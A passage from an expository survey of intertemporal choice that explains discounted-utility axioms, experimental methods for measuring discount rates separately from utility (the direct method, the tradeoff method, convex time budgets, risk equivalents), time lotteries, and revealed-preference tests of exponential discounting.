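Stationarity is a much stronger assumption when income is uncertain. Bastianello and Faro describe a firm choosing between solar and carbon technology before an election. Solar will earn a subsidy of 10 in 2021 if the Democrats win, and carbon will earn the same if the Republicans win. The firm thinks both results equally likely and is indifferent. Now suppose that the subsidies come a year later and that the firm also gets a tax cut worth 7 in 2021 if the Republicans win, whichever technology it chooses. Stationarity, extended to uncertain income, implies that the firm is still indifferent. But with solar the firm now gets something whoever wins, while with carbon it gets both the subsidy and the tax cut if the Republicans win and nothing if the Democrats do, so a cautious manager would choose solar.

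Bastianello and Faro prove that the extended axiom, together with the other postulates, characterises a discounted sum of expected utilities. A weaker axiom allows for the cautious manager. It applies only if the inserted income is high in the same circumstances as the income that follows it, and so can't serve as a hedge. Under the weaker axiom, a person still discounts exponentially but weights events with numbers that need not add up like probabilities.

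*Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) extends the discounted sum to projects whose next step depends on how the previous one turned out, such as a draft that may need small edits or a complete rewrite. Chen and Urgun start with finite streams of lotteries without branching. Since every stream ends, they need no tail condition, but they must assume impatience. They also assume that adding an empty period at the end of a stream makes no difference, which forces u(0) = 0. Only the scale of u is then free, as in *One-Switch Discount Functions*.

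For branching projects, the conditions give a recursive formula for a project's value, u(now) + δρ(values of the possible continuations). The function ρ must be continuous and rise with each continuation's value. It can be an expected value, or the lowest expected value under several probability estimates. When each project's future is certain, the formula reduces to the discounted sum, with the same u and δ for every project.

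## Measuring discounting and utility separately with streams

Choices between single dated outcomes cannot separate D from u, but choices between streams can. The direct method measures D without requiring knowledge of u. The tradeoff method first measures u, which does not require knowing D, and then uses u to find D. Convex time budgets let a person divide money between two dates, and researchers use a formula for utility to estimate both functions from her choices. All three methods assume that people add up discounted utilities, so they depend on independence across periods.

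### The direct method

*Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between an extra $10 a week in weeks 1 to 30 and an extra $10 a week in weeks 31 to 65. The two periods must then have the same total discount weight, however much she values an extra $10.

To see why in general, write C(A) for the sum of the discount weights of the weeks in a set A. A stream that pays a larger amount a in those weeks and a smaller amount b in all the others has the value

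C(A)u(a) + [C(all) − C(A)]u(b) = C(A)[u(a) − u(b)] + C(all)u(b).

If the larger amount arrives in the weeks of another set B instead, C(B) replaces C(A) and nothing else changes. The first stream is therefore better by

[C(A) − C(B)] × [u(a) − u(b)].

The second factor is positive because a is better than b. She is indifferent exactly when C(A) = C(B), so utility has dropped out.

An experimenter can trace the whole discount function by repeated halving:

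1. Set the total weight of a period, such as 52 weeks, to 1.
2. Find the week that divides the period into two parts in which the same weekly payment is equally good. Each part has weight 1/2.
3. Find the midpoint of each part in the same way. The weights up to these midpoints are 1/4 and 3/4.
4. Continue until the points are close enough together.

Attema and colleagues tried this with 104 students in Rotterdam. They excluded seven who answered erratically, including at least two who had ignored all future payments because they had no bank account, and analysed the answers of the other 97. Each question was a choice list in which the dividing week moved from row to row. In each of the five sessions, one randomly selected student received the payments from one of their choices, by bank transfer on the dates in the stream.

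| Share of the year's total weight | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer (weeks) | 5.55 | 11.47 | 24.47 | 37.77 | 44.50 |
| Answer with no discounting | 6.5 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 45.5 |

The first eighth of the weight covers 5.55 weeks and the last eighth covers 7.5, so an average week in the last stretch has 5.55/7.5 = 0.74 times the weight of an average week in the first. The centres of the two stretches are about 45 weeks apart, which implies an annual discount rate of about 34 per cent with continuous compounding. Attema and colleagues report 35 per cent.

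They also measured the same students with a utility-based method. The students stated which amounts in later weeks were as good as €90 in week 3, and the researchers used utility functions estimated from choices between lotteries to convert the answers into weights. This method also gave 35 per cent. The two methods agreed less well for individual students. Fitting an exponential function to each student's answers gave a median rate of 0.002 a week under the direct method and 0.006 under the utility-based method, or roughly 10 and 30 per cent a year. The correlation between the two methods' measures of a student's impatience was only about 0.25.

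A practical weakness is that the midpoint barely moves with the discount rate when the period is short. Over one year, someone with an annual rate r puts the midpoint about r/8 of a year before the centre, so a one-week change in her answer shifts the estimated rate by about 15 percentage points. The median midpoint was 25.5 weeks. A student who did not discount could have given that answer, because the lists used whole weeks and such a student would have been indifferent at 26. It is therefore not surprising that the evidence on whether impatience declined over the year depended on how the researchers rounded the answers.

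The method also allows tests of independence. If it has located each quarter of the weight correctly, a payment throughout the second quarter must be as good as the same payment throughout the third, so the midpoint between the 1/4 point and the 3/4 point should be the 1/2 point. Attema and colleagues rejected this statistically, although 54 of the 97 students satisfied it exactly and 80 came within a week of it. A payment throughout the first quarter must also be as good as one throughout the last, and this test did not reject independence. Rounding made an exact match impossible, but 55 students had the smallest possible difference, half a week.

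These individual results are less reassuring than they look, because being within a week is a loose standard. Even someone who discounts at 35 per cent a year puts the midpoint of a half-year stretch only about 0.6 weeks before its centre.

The method also assumes that a delay has the same weight for all amounts. If people discount small amounts more steeply, the measured weights apply only to payments close in size to those in the experiment.

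### Twenty years of money and health

The direct method is more sensitive over long periods. For *Discounting health and money* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018), professional interviewers visited 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region and asked them to make hypothetical choices about the next 20 years. For the money questions, people imagined having 20 per cent more purchasing power for part of that time. For the health questions, they imagined a mild but constant back pain that a weekly dose of pills would cure for part of that time.

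In one of the study's examples, a 40-year-old prefers having the improvement from age 40 to 50 over having it from 50 to 60. She also prefers 40 to 45 over 45 to 60. She would rather have it from 43 to 60 than from 40 to 43, but prefers 40 to 44 over 44 to 60. Her midpoint is therefore between 43 and 44, and the researchers put it at 43.5. If she discounts exponentially, her annual rate is about 19 per cent.

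The median estimated discount rates were 6.5 per cent for money and 2.2 per cent for health. At 6.5 per cent, half the total discount weight of the 20 years falls in about the first 7 years instead of the first 10, a much larger shift than in the one-year experiment. Because utility cancels, differences in its curvature between money and health cannot explain the gap between the two rates. Exponential discounting fitted best for about half the participants in each domain. The researchers compared it only with four other one-parameter functions, because five answers per person were too few to estimate most two-parameter ones.

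Attema and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the method. Someone with a 5 per cent discount rate should find $262.50 in a year as good as $250 now, but many people regard the extra $12.50 as negligible and the year's wait as a real drawback. Choices between long runs of payments avoid this comparison. But the method cannot be the whole explanation, since it gave a rate of 35 per cent for the students in Rotterdam. The studies also differed in their participants, periods, rewards and incentives.

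### The tradeoff method

The tradeoff method starts with utility. Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt (2010), in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*, adapted it from a procedure for choices under risk by Wakker and Deneffe. The experimenter chooses two amounts to be received now, called gauge outcomes, and keeps them the same throughout. Suppose they are $36 and $225, and that the other payment arrives in a year. In the notation (now, in a year), a person might give these answers:

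- ($36, **$100**) ~ ($225, $0)
- ($36, **$400**) ~ ($225, $100)
- ($36, **$900**) ~ ($225, $400)
- ($36, **$1,600**) ~ ($225, $900)

Her answers are in bold, and each becomes part of the next question. Under discounted utility, the first two indifferences give

D(1)[u(100) − u(0)] = u(225) − u(36)
D(1)[u(400) − u(100)] = u(225) − u(36).

The right-hand sides are equal, so the rise from $0 to $100 adds as much utility as the rise from $100 to $400. The experimenter doesn't need to know D(1). The same argument applies to the remaining answers. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1,600) = 1 gives u(100) = 0.25, u(400) = 0.5 and u(900) = 0.75.

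The second stage measures D with single dated outcomes, which are enough now that the first stage has fixed the shape of u. Suppose the person's present equivalent of $1,600 in a year is $1,296. Then D(1) = u(1,296), since u(1,600) = 1. Drawing a straight line between the known utilities of $900 and $1,600 gives D(1) ≈ 0.89. Her answers were generated from square-root utility and D(1) = 0.9, so the straight line causes a small error, which more closely spaced amounts would reduce. Assuming linear utility would have given D(1) = 0.81. Present equivalents of $1,600 at other delays give the rest of D.

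Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed 70 students individually and analysed the responses of 67. For gains, the gauge outcomes were a 50% chance of €2,000 and a 50% chance of €500, both resolved now. The researchers used lotteries to discourage students from subtracting one amount from another, and because pilot sessions suggested that lotteries helped people treat the two dates separately. This requires only that each student values the two lotteries in the same way throughout, not a particular theory of risk. The students then repeated the procedure with losses.

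| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Median amounts at equal steps of utility (€) | 570; 1,020; 1,590; 2,280; 3,030; 3,780 | 750; 1,440; 2,130; 3,000; 3,750; 4,500 |
| Median exponent of a fitted power function | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Median D(1) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Median D(4) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Median annual rate over three months | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Median annual rate over four years | 8.0% | 4.6% |

For gains, the steps in money widen from about €500 to €750, so utility is slightly concave. For losses, the steps hardly change. The most common pattern, found in 20 of the 67 students, was concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses. Only five students had concave utility for both, as economists usually assume.

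The students discounted losses less than gains at every delay. The researchers first measured utility u separately for gains and losses, so the difference lies in the discount function D. Choices between single outcomes could not have established this.

For gains, annual discount rates fell with delay for 55 students, but not by much. Exponential discounting fit best for 23 students for gains and 26 for losses, while the quasi-hyperbolic function fit best for only nine and five, respectively. The median β was 0.99, so the typical student had almost no special preference for immediate money. Assuming linear utility would have changed the median weights only slightly, but many individuals' weights a lot.

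The method's main risk is that an error in one answer carries over to later ones. If the person in the example had said $120 instead of $100 and then answered accurately, her later answers would have been about $439, $958 and $1,677. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such errors had little effect. When they repeated the first question for gains at the end of the sequence, the median answer was €510, compared with €570 the first time.

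All the choices were hypothetical, since the amounts were large and some payments were four years away. The students thought aloud as they answered, and hardly any mentioned borrowing or lending. Most talked about what they could buy, which suggests they were not just comparing the offers with market interest rates.

### Convex time budgets

A choice list makes a person take all her money at one date. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, let people divide it between two dates. In a typical question, a participant allocates 100 tokens, each worth $0.16 on the earlier date or $0.20 on the later one. Giving up a dollar on the earlier date adds R = 0.20/0.16 = 1.25 dollars on the later one. If she takes x dollars earlier and y dollars later, then Rx + y = 20.

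Suppose that neither date is today, that the dates are k days apart, and that she maximises u(x) + δ^k u(y), where δ is now a daily discount factor. If she divides the money, she cannot gain by moving a little of it between the dates. The last dollar she takes early must therefore add as much utility as the R dollars it would have become:

u′(x) = δ^k R u′(y).

With u(x) = x^a and a below 1, this becomes (x/y)^(a−1) = δ^k R. Taking logarithms gives

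ln(x/y) = [k ln δ + ln R] / (a − 1).

How her division changes with the return R determines a, the curvature of utility. Given a, how it changes with the delay k determines δ. Suppose that, for the same delay, she takes $11.05 early and $8.95 late when R = 1, and $7.95 early and $10.06 late when R = 1.25. Since ln(x/y) falls by 0.446 as ln R rises by 0.223, 1/(a − 1) = −2 and a = 0.5. The first answer then gives ln(δ^k) = −0.105, so the discount weight for the delay is 0.9.

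When the earlier date is today, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter discounts by βδ^k instead of δ^k. Comparing the division she chooses in this case with the one she chooses when both dates are in the future therefore gives β.

Andreoni and Sprenger asked 97 students in San Diego 45 such questions. The earlier date was the same day, a week or five weeks away, and the later date came 35, 70 or 98 days after it. To make the dates equally convenient, the researchers sent every payment to the student's campus mailbox. They also gave each student a $5 thank-you payment on each date, so that taking all the tokens at one date did not save a trip to the mailbox.

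The main estimates were an annual discount rate of 30 per cent, an exponent a of 0.92 and a β of 1.004. Among students whose parameters could be estimated individually, the median rate was 41 per cent and the median exponent was 0.97. Payments for "today" arrived a few hours after the choice, so the result does not rule out a bias towards truly immediate rewards.

The curvature estimate depends on whether it includes people's other spending. Suppose someone takes all $20 early. If only the experiment's money is counted, her consumption is $20 on the early date and $0 on the later one, which suggests that she has no desire to spread it. Adding $7.05 a day, the students' average reported spending, makes it $27.05 and $7.05, which is smoother and so implies more curvature. With one estimation method, including this spending reduced the exponent from 0.90 to 0.71 and the discount rate from 37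 to 25 per cent.

### Choices at the endpoints

About 70 per cent of the students' choices allocated all the tokens to one date, and 36 of the 97 students never divided them. Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2013), in *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, object that Andreoni and Sprenger's estimates explain the average division but don't account for this pattern. They say the theories in question imply either that people always allocate everything to one date or that they never do.

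Average allocations can be misleading. Suppose 100 people have linear utility and different discount factors. If 40 of them put everything on the later date at R = 1.11 and 70 do so at R = 1.25, the average share taken early falls from 60 to 30 per cent. This looks like a gradual response by people who prefer to spread their money over both dates, even though each person puts all of it on one date.

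The individual estimates avoid this problem for people who always choose endpoints, since the procedure gives them exponents very close to 1. The other 61 students are harder cases because about half of their choices were also endpoints. If a is below 1 and a person has no other consumption, they should never choose an endpoint, because marginal utility is infinite on a date with zero consumption. Allowing for other consumption makes endpoints possible, but the estimated curvature then depends on how much other consumption the researcher assumes.

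Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015), in *Measuring Time Preferences: A Comparison of Experimental Methods*, reply that endpoints are informative. Someone who chooses an endpoint when she could have divided the money probably has nearly linear utility, whereas a choice list forces her to an endpoint whatever her utility. They tested 64 students with simplified budgets of six options each, and with choice lists that used lotteries to correct for the curvature of utility. The two methods fitted the choices used for estimation equally well, but the budgets better predicted other intertemporal choices. This supports the budgets as a tool for prediction, but it does not explain why the same person sometimes chooses an endpoint and sometimes divides the money.

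### Which method to use, and what happens if independence fails

| Purpose | Method | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Discount weights for salaries, pensions or lasting health states | Direct method | Imprecise over short periods; unsuitable for infrequent payments; does not measure u |
| The shape of an individual's utility, for gains or losses | Tradeoff method | Errors carry over; large, distant payments are expensive to make real |
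| A few parameters for predicting how people allocate money over time | Convex time budgets | Requires formulas for u and D; many endpoint choices |

A failure of independence affects each method differently, and in the direct method it changes the measured discount weights. Suppose someone does not discount at all but likes her income to rise, and values an improvement during the year as much as two extra weekly payments. She then finds weekly payments in the first 27 weeks of the year as good as weekly payments in the last 25. An experimenter who attributes the whole difference to discounting estimates a rate of about −15 per cent a year. In the Paris study, about 30 per cent of participants had negative rates for money and 44 per cent for health. Attema and colleagues point out that people often prefer improving sequences, so some of these negative rates may reflect a taste for improvement.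 The direct method's advantage is that a few more questions can test for such problems.

In the tradeoff method, an effect of one payment on the utility of another mainly distorts the estimate of utility. Suppose that receiving $225 now instead of $36 reduces the utility of any payment next year by 10 per cent. The person in the earlier example would then answer $100, $361, $734 and $1,183 instead of $100, $400, $900 and $1,600. The experimenter would still treat the steps between her answers as equal in utility, and would conclude that her utility is less concave than it is. The estimate of D(1) would change less, from 0.89 to 0.87. Abdellaoui and colleagues used lotteries partly to make such effects less likely, but did not test for them.

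Convex time budgets with only two dates cannot show whether payments on other dates would change how a person divides her money. A taste for receiving something on both dates would look like curved utility, and a dislike of small payments would look like linear utility. But a person who splits her money between the dates still reveals the rate at which she will exchange later dollars for earlier ones at that division, whatever formula describes her preferences. Bommier and Lanz, who analyse Andreoni and Sprenger's data, describe the discount factor as this rate of exchange when consumption is the same at both dates. If someone takes equal amounts when R = 1.11, and her other consumption is also equal, her discount factor for that delay is 1/1.11, or about 0.9, at that level of consumption, but it need not be the same at other levels.

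A researcher can measure these rates of exchange without assuming the discounted sum. Sun uses choice lists in which one option always pays, for example, €20 on both dates, while the other pays only on the later date, an amount that falls from €60 to €20 down the list. Lists that use other ratios between the two payments give more points on the same indifference curve, the set of pairs that are as good as €20 on both dates. The method requires only that a continuous, increasing function can represent preferences, and this requirement does not apply to options that pay everything on the earlier date. The exception mattered because participants showed a special preference for receiving everything early. Such a preference would also produce endpoint choices in a convex time budget, even among people who otherwise like to spread their money.

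## Measuring discounting and utility separately with lotteries

An experimenter can also find the shape of u without streams, by asking a person to choose between lotteries that pay out immediately. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, and between $25 now for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing now. With u(0) = 0, the second indifference gives u(25) = 0.5 × u(100). If u(x) = x^a, then 0.25^a = 0.5, so a = 0.5. The first indifference then gives √81 = δ√100, so δ = 0.9. This person's choices between dated outcomes fit δ = 0.81 with linear utility equally well, but someone with linear utility would be indifferent between the lottery and $50 for sure.

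The power function is convenient but not necessary. The experimenter could instead ask what chance of $100 now is as good as $81 now for sure. If the answer is 90 per cent, then u(81) = 0.9 × u(100) and δ = 0.9, whatever the shape of u between those amounts.

### Danish discount rates

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, used this approach with 253 adults from across Denmark. Each participant completed lists of choices, some between two lotteries and others between a sum of money and a larger sum later. In the lottery lists, one option had two similar prizes and the other had one much larger and one much smaller prize. The chance of the better prize rose from row to row, so a participant who switched to the riskier option further down the list had more concave utility. The researchers estimated the utility function and the discount rate together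 from both sets of answers.

"Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences" reports a discount rate of 25.2 per cent a year when utility is assumed to be linear. Estimating the utility function and the discount rate together lowered the rate to 10.1 per cent. The estimated utility function was proportional to x^0.259, where x is the payment plus 118 kroner of ordinary daily spending. At a rate of 25.2 per cent, someone with linear utility is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,756 kroner in a year. Under the estimated function, the first payment adds 4.59 units of utility to a day's spending and the second adds 5.06, which is only 10.1 per cent more. This result depends on the 118 kroner, since the same exponent with no other spending would give a rate of 6 per cent.

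The method also assumes that people weight probabilities at face value. Suppose the person who accepts $25 in place of an even chance of $100 weights that chance at only 0.42. Then u(25) = 0.42 × u(100), so a is about 0.63 and δ about 0.88, and her discount rate is 14 per cent instead of 11. Panin and co-authors, in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, found the same bias in experimental data, where assuming expected utility made estimated discount rates systematically too low.

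### Whether risk and time share a utility function

A person can satisfy expected utility exactly and still have a utility function for lotteries that differs from the one she adds up across dates. Suppose someone ranks sure streams by S, the sum of √x discounted at δ = 0.9, but values a lottery over streams by the average of S², not S. Squaring does not change her ranking of sure streams, so she is still indifferent between $100 now and $27.70 both now and in a year. But she is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, so the lottery method gives linear utility and δ = 0.81.

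These numbers correctly describe how she trades delay against probability, since an 81 per cent chance of $100 now is as good to her as $100 in a year. But they give the wrong prediction about saving. If she had $100 to spend over two years and earned no interest, they would imply that she spends it all in the first year, when in fact she would keep about $45 for the second.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, looked for such a difference with convex time budgets, in which people divide money between two dates. Eighty students in San Diego made 14 divisions under each of six sets of probabilities. The earlier payment was always a week away, and the later one came four or eight weeks after it. Both payments were certain in one condition, and in another each had a 50 per cent chance of being sent, decided by separate die rolls at the end of the session.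 Expected discounted utility predicts identical divisions in these two conditions, because halving both probabilities halves the value of every division.

The students put everything on one date in 81 per cent of the divisions with certain payments, but in only 26 per cent with risky ones. Only 12 of the 80 made the same choices in both cases, and the others changed their division in 11 of the 14 questions on average. Other conditions kept the ratio of the two probabilities fixed. When the chances were 100 per cent for the earlier payment and 80 per cent for the later one, students gave the earlier date about 15 percentage points more of the budget than when the chances were 50 and 40 per cent. When only the later payment was certain, they favoured the later date by about as much. When all payments were risky, their choices came close to the predictions of expected discounted utility.

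Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a direct preference for certainty, with nearly linear utility for sure payments and more concave utility for risky ones. If so, Andersen and colleagues used too much curvature to correct choices between sure payments, and their discount rate is too low. A preference for certainty could also explain some apparent bias towards the present, since people may see an immediate payment as the only certain one.

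However, the two separate die rolls gave students a reason to divide their money. A student who put $20 on one date had a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, while one who put $10 on each date had a 25 per cent chance. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, removed this way of reducing risk in two experiments. In the first, 81 Australian students answered choice lists, which do not allow division. Making the payments risky hardly changed their answers and had a negligible effect on discount rates estimated by the Danish method. In the second, students divided their money as before, but a single lottery decided whether they received both payments or neither. This cut the difference between how they divided risky and certain payments by just over half.

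A person who averages a concave function of S would divide her money more evenly when the lotteries are separate. With a single lottery, she receives either the whole stream or nothing, so she should choose the stream with the highest S, as she would under certainty. Concavity therefore explains the part of the effect that disappeared but not the part that remained. Other Danish evidence also points to concavity. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that people are averse to correlation between their incomes at different dates. They prefer a good payment at one date and a poor one at the other to a gamble between two good payments and two poor ones, whereas a plain sum of utilities implies that they would be indifferent.

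Further comments on the 2012 paper appeared under the same title. Miao and Zhong (2015) ran a richer experiment and found support for separate attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption, but not for a preference for certainty. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed that probability weighting explains the even divisions if people care about the combined risk of the two payments. *Risk preferences may be time preferences* defends expected discounted utility by arguing that the original analysis confused income with consumption. A student who can save and borrow will take sure money at whichever date pays more, and spread risky money to reduce the risk of ending up with nothing. Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) replied that the comments supported their main claim, that risk preferences cannot stand in for a desire for smooth payments over time. Miao and Zhong's results do support that claim, but they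 contradict the explanation based on a preference for certainty.

### Risk equivalents

An experimenter can measure discounting without measuring u by offering the same prize in both options. Suppose someone is indifferent between a 90 per cent chance of $100 now and $100 for sure in a year. Then 0.9 × u(100) = D(1)u(100), and dividing by u(100) gives D(1) = 0.9. Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2024), in *Time for Tea*, call their method of comparing delay with risk "risk equivalents".

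Distorted probabilities would affect this simple calculation unless the person distorts delays in the same way. According to *RISK IN TIME*, she might do so because future payments are inherently uncertain and people weight that uncertainty as they weight other probabilities. If a payment in a year feels like a 90 per cent chance of payment, whatever weight she gives to 90 per cent appears on both sides and cancels. Abdellaoui and colleagues say their method remains valid under several models with biased perceptions of time and risk. The method does not settle which δ belongs in a sum over dates, because the person who averages S² would answer 81 per cent.

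The researchers used the method in a field experiment in India to measure discount rates for money and for drinking tea. The rates were related to the curvature of utility when measured with traditional methods, but not when measured with risk equivalents. Risk equivalents also narrowed the gap between the rates for money and for tea. Curvature alone can produce such gaps, which can then be mistaken for evidence that people discount some goods more than others. Someone with the same D for both goods gives up a larger share of the one with the more concave utility to get it sooner.

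### Lotteries over dates

A lottery can also fix the prize and make the date random, as when a company chooses between projects that may finish early or late. With δ = 0.9, a prize received in five years has 0.590 of the utility it would have today. An even chance of receiving it today or in ten years has (1 + 0.349)/2 = 0.674 of that utility. Expected discounted utility therefore predicts that a person prefers the random date, although the average wait is also five years, and that she is indifferent between the random date and a sure wait of 3.74 years.

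Raising D and u to a common power does not remove the predicted preference for the random date. If q is the weight of a five-year delay, then under exponential discounting the weight of a ten-year delay is q². The random date is worth (1 + q²)/2, which exceeds q by (1 − q)²/2, a positive amount for every q below 1. With δ = 0.99 the random date is as good as a wait of 4.87 years, and with δ = 0.5 it is as good as a wait of one year. Hyperbolic discounting implies the same preference, as does any discount function that flattens as the delay grows.

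Many people instead choose a sure date over a random one with the same average. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real payments in which almost all participants did so at least once. Mu and colleagues report that, in the version with delays of up to 12 weeks, 2.9 per cent of participants took the random date in all five questions, 12.4 per cent always took the sure date, and 84.7 per cent did each at least once. Surveys of managers have had mixed results. According to *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022), most respondents in a 2003 survey by Chesson and Viscusi chose the random date, whereas the 146 managers whom Onay and Öncüler surveyed in 2007 tended to prefer the sure one.

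A negative power does remove the prediction. The formula −1/(0.9^t √x) ranks dated outcomes exactly as 0.9^t √x does, but someone who averages it over a lottery gives $100 in five years a score of −0.169 and the even chance of $100 now or in ten years a score of −0.193. She therefore takes the sure date. She also has a strange preference about pairing prizes with dates:

| Even chance of | Score |
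|---|---|
| $100 now or $25 in ten years | −0.337 |
| $25 now or $100 in ten years | −0.243 |

She would rather have the larger prize come later, because she considers $25 in ten years so bad that she will give up a lot to avoid it. DeJarnette and colleagues call the opposite preference, for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date, stochastic impatience. They prove that in a very broad class of models, anyone who even once chooses a sure date over a random date with the same average violates stochastic impatience.

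They offer two ways out. One is to accept the strange pairing. The other is to apply expected utility only within each date, so that a person replaces the lottery at each date with an equally good sure amount and then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. Suppose she finds a 50 per cent chance of $100 only as good as a sure $10. A lottery that pays $100 either now or in ten years, with equal chances, is then worth √10 × (1 + 0.349) = 4.26, less than the 5.90 for $100 in five years. She still prefers to pair the larger prize with the earlier date.

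Pan shows that a person can satisfy expected utility and stochastic impatience and still always prefer sure dates if her impatience increases with delay, as it does for some people. One example is a person whose discount weights fall like d^(t²).

### Stationarity with random delays

Mu and colleagues keep stationarity and extend it to random dates. Suppose a prize x at a random time T is at least as good as a prize y at a random time S. Their axiom is that this remains true when both prizes are postponed by the same delay, which may be random but must be independent of T and S. Let Φ(T) be the sure delay that is as good as T for a given prize.

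1. **Φ(T) does not depend on the prize.** Suppose $81 now is as good as $100 in a year. Postponing both by T makes $81 at T as good as $100 at T + 1. For the $100 prize, a wait of T + 1 is as good as a wait of Φ(T) + 1, and $100 after that wait is as good as $81 after Φ(T). Hence Φ(T) is also the right sure delay for $81.
2. **Φ adds up.** If T and S are independent, replacing T by Φ(T) and then S by Φ(S) never changes the value of the option, so Φ(T + S) = Φ(T) + Φ(S).
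3. **Discounting is exponential in Φ.** Replacing every random date by its sure equivalent leaves only ordinary dated outcomes, to which Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem applies. The value of x at T is therefore u(x)e^(−rΦ(T)).

Mu and colleagues then find every Φ that adds up in this way and never gives a later date a smaller value. Each is a weighted average of the functions K_a(T) = (1/a) ln E[e^(aT)], where E denotes the expected value and a can be any number. For an even chance of now or ten years, these functions give:

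| a | Equivalent sure delay | Attitude to random dates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.105 | 3.74 years | likes them, as in expected discounted utility with δ = 0.9 |
| 0 (the average) | 5 years | indifferent |
| 0.105 | 6.26 years | dislikes them |

Averages of these functions can describe the mixed behaviour in the experiment. In an example from Mu and colleagues, a person chooses when to receive $1,000. In the first choice, she can have it after one day or take a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of getting it now and a 1 per cent chance of waiting 100 days. In the second, she can have it after 99 days or take a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of getting it now and a 99 per cent chance of waiting 100 days. With delays in days and equal weights on K₁ and K₋₁, the first lottery is equivalent to a sure wait of about 48 days, so she chooses the sure one-day wait. The second is equivalent to a sure wait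 of about 52 days, so she chooses the lottery.

Choices between random dates determine Φ uniquely, but r can still be any positive number, just as δ could be any number below 1 for sure dates. An equivalent delay of 3.74 years implies a discount factor of 0.9 only if we also assume that the person maximises expected discounted utility. Without that assumption, the delay measures her attitude to random dates, and someone whose equivalent delay is 6.26 years is also impatient.

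A stronger version of the axiom also covers delays that are not independent of T and S. Mu and colleagues compare a traveller who must buy a train or plane ticket at the start of the month with one who can buy it on the day. If travel times are the same all month, both should make the same choice. If holidays make journeys slower on some days, the first traveller has to work out the journey times for each possible day, and may not manage it. The stronger axiom requires the two to agree even then, which rules out averages of K_a and leaves only a single K_a.

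The averages are useful for groups. If the members share a utility function but have different discount factors, a group that maximises expected discounted utility can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's discount factor. Mu and colleagues show that a group that instead averages the members' values of rΦ(T) can respect these preferences without letting one member decide. For example, if two equally weighted members have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the group treats an even chance of waiting zero or ten years as equivalent to a sure wait of 3.84 years, and its choices remain stationary.

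## Testing whether observed choices fit the axioms

The representation theorems start from a person's ranking of every possible option, but an experimenter observes only a few dozen choices and must work out whether any u and D are consistent with them.

### Contradictions among a few choices

No u and δ can fit someone who prefers $100 now to $110 in a week but $110 in 11 weeks to $100 in 10, because she violates stationarity. With t in weeks, taking logarithms of δ^t u(x) turns her preferences into two inequalities:

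ln u(100) > ln u(110) + ln δ
ln u(110) + 11 ln δ > ln u(100) + 10 ln δ.

Subtracting 10 ln δ from both sides of the lower inequality gives the reverse of the upper one.

A choice is weaker evidence than a strict preference, because the person may have been indifferent. Suppose she takes $100 now over $110 in a week, and $110 in 11 weeks over $100 in 10. Discounted utility fits both choices if u(100) = δu(110), which makes her indifferent each time. The experimenter can rule this out by delaying the $110 in the second choice to 12 weeks. If she still takes it, discounted utility can't fit both choices. To see why, note that choices between single dated outcomes don't determine δ, so we can set ln δ = −1 and measure the logarithm of utility in weeks of waiting. Her first choice then implies that going from $100 to $110 is worth at most one week's wait, and her second implies that it is worth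 at least two.

Dziewulski (2015), in *Revealed time-preference*, extends this reasoning to any finite set of choices. Each choice limits how many weeks of waiting the difference between two amounts can be worth. Exponential discounting fails only if some of these limits form a loop that makes an amount worth more than itself. To look for a loop, the experimenter takes a subset of the choices, lists the chosen amounts and the rejected amounts from largest to smallest, and adds up the delays for each list. The subset contradicts exponential discounting if each rejected amount is at least as large as the chosen amount in the same position and the chosen options have at least as much total delay, unless the two lists of amounts are identical and the total delays are equal. In the example, both lists are $110 and $100, but the chosen options have 12 weeks of delay and the rejected ones 11.

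Testing the more general D(t)u(x) means comparing the delays one by one as well, since their total no longer has any special meaning. Dziewulski gives an example with four choices, here with delays in years:

- $20 in three years over $10 now
- $5 now over $15 in three years
- $15 now over $20 in one year
- $10 in two years over $5 now

These choices are consistent with a complete ranking in which more money and earlier dates are better. But if we write each choice as an inequality and multiply all four, the utilities and D(3) cancel, leaving D(2) ≥ D(1), which contradicts impatience.

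We can test decreasing impatience in a similar way. Suppose someone chooses $110 in a week over $100 now, but $100 in 10 weeks over $111 in 11 weeks. Her discount weight must then fall by a larger fraction in the eleventh week than in the first, which violates decreasing impatience.

Some questionnaires cannot produce such contradictions. Suppose every question compares $100 now with some later payment, and a participant is indifferent between $100 now, $120 in one year and $150 in two years. Any decreasing weights D(1) and D(2) fit these answers if u(120) = u(100)/D(1) and u(150) = u(100)/D(2). Dziewulski proves that whenever answers to such a questionnaire fit some V(x, t), they also fit discounted utility with any discount function. He names several well-known studies with this design, including Coller and Williams's from 1999.

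### Pass rates for 27 questions

Dziewulski applied his tests to data that Kirby and Petry published in 2004. They had asked 178 adults, 134 of whom abused alcohol, cocaine or heroin, to make 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The amounts and delays varied from one choice to the next.

There are 134,217,728 ways to answer 27 choices between two dated outcomes. Only 13,013 of them fit some V(x, t) that rises with the amount and falls with the delay, yet 146 of the 178 participants gave one of these. People answering at random would almost never do so.

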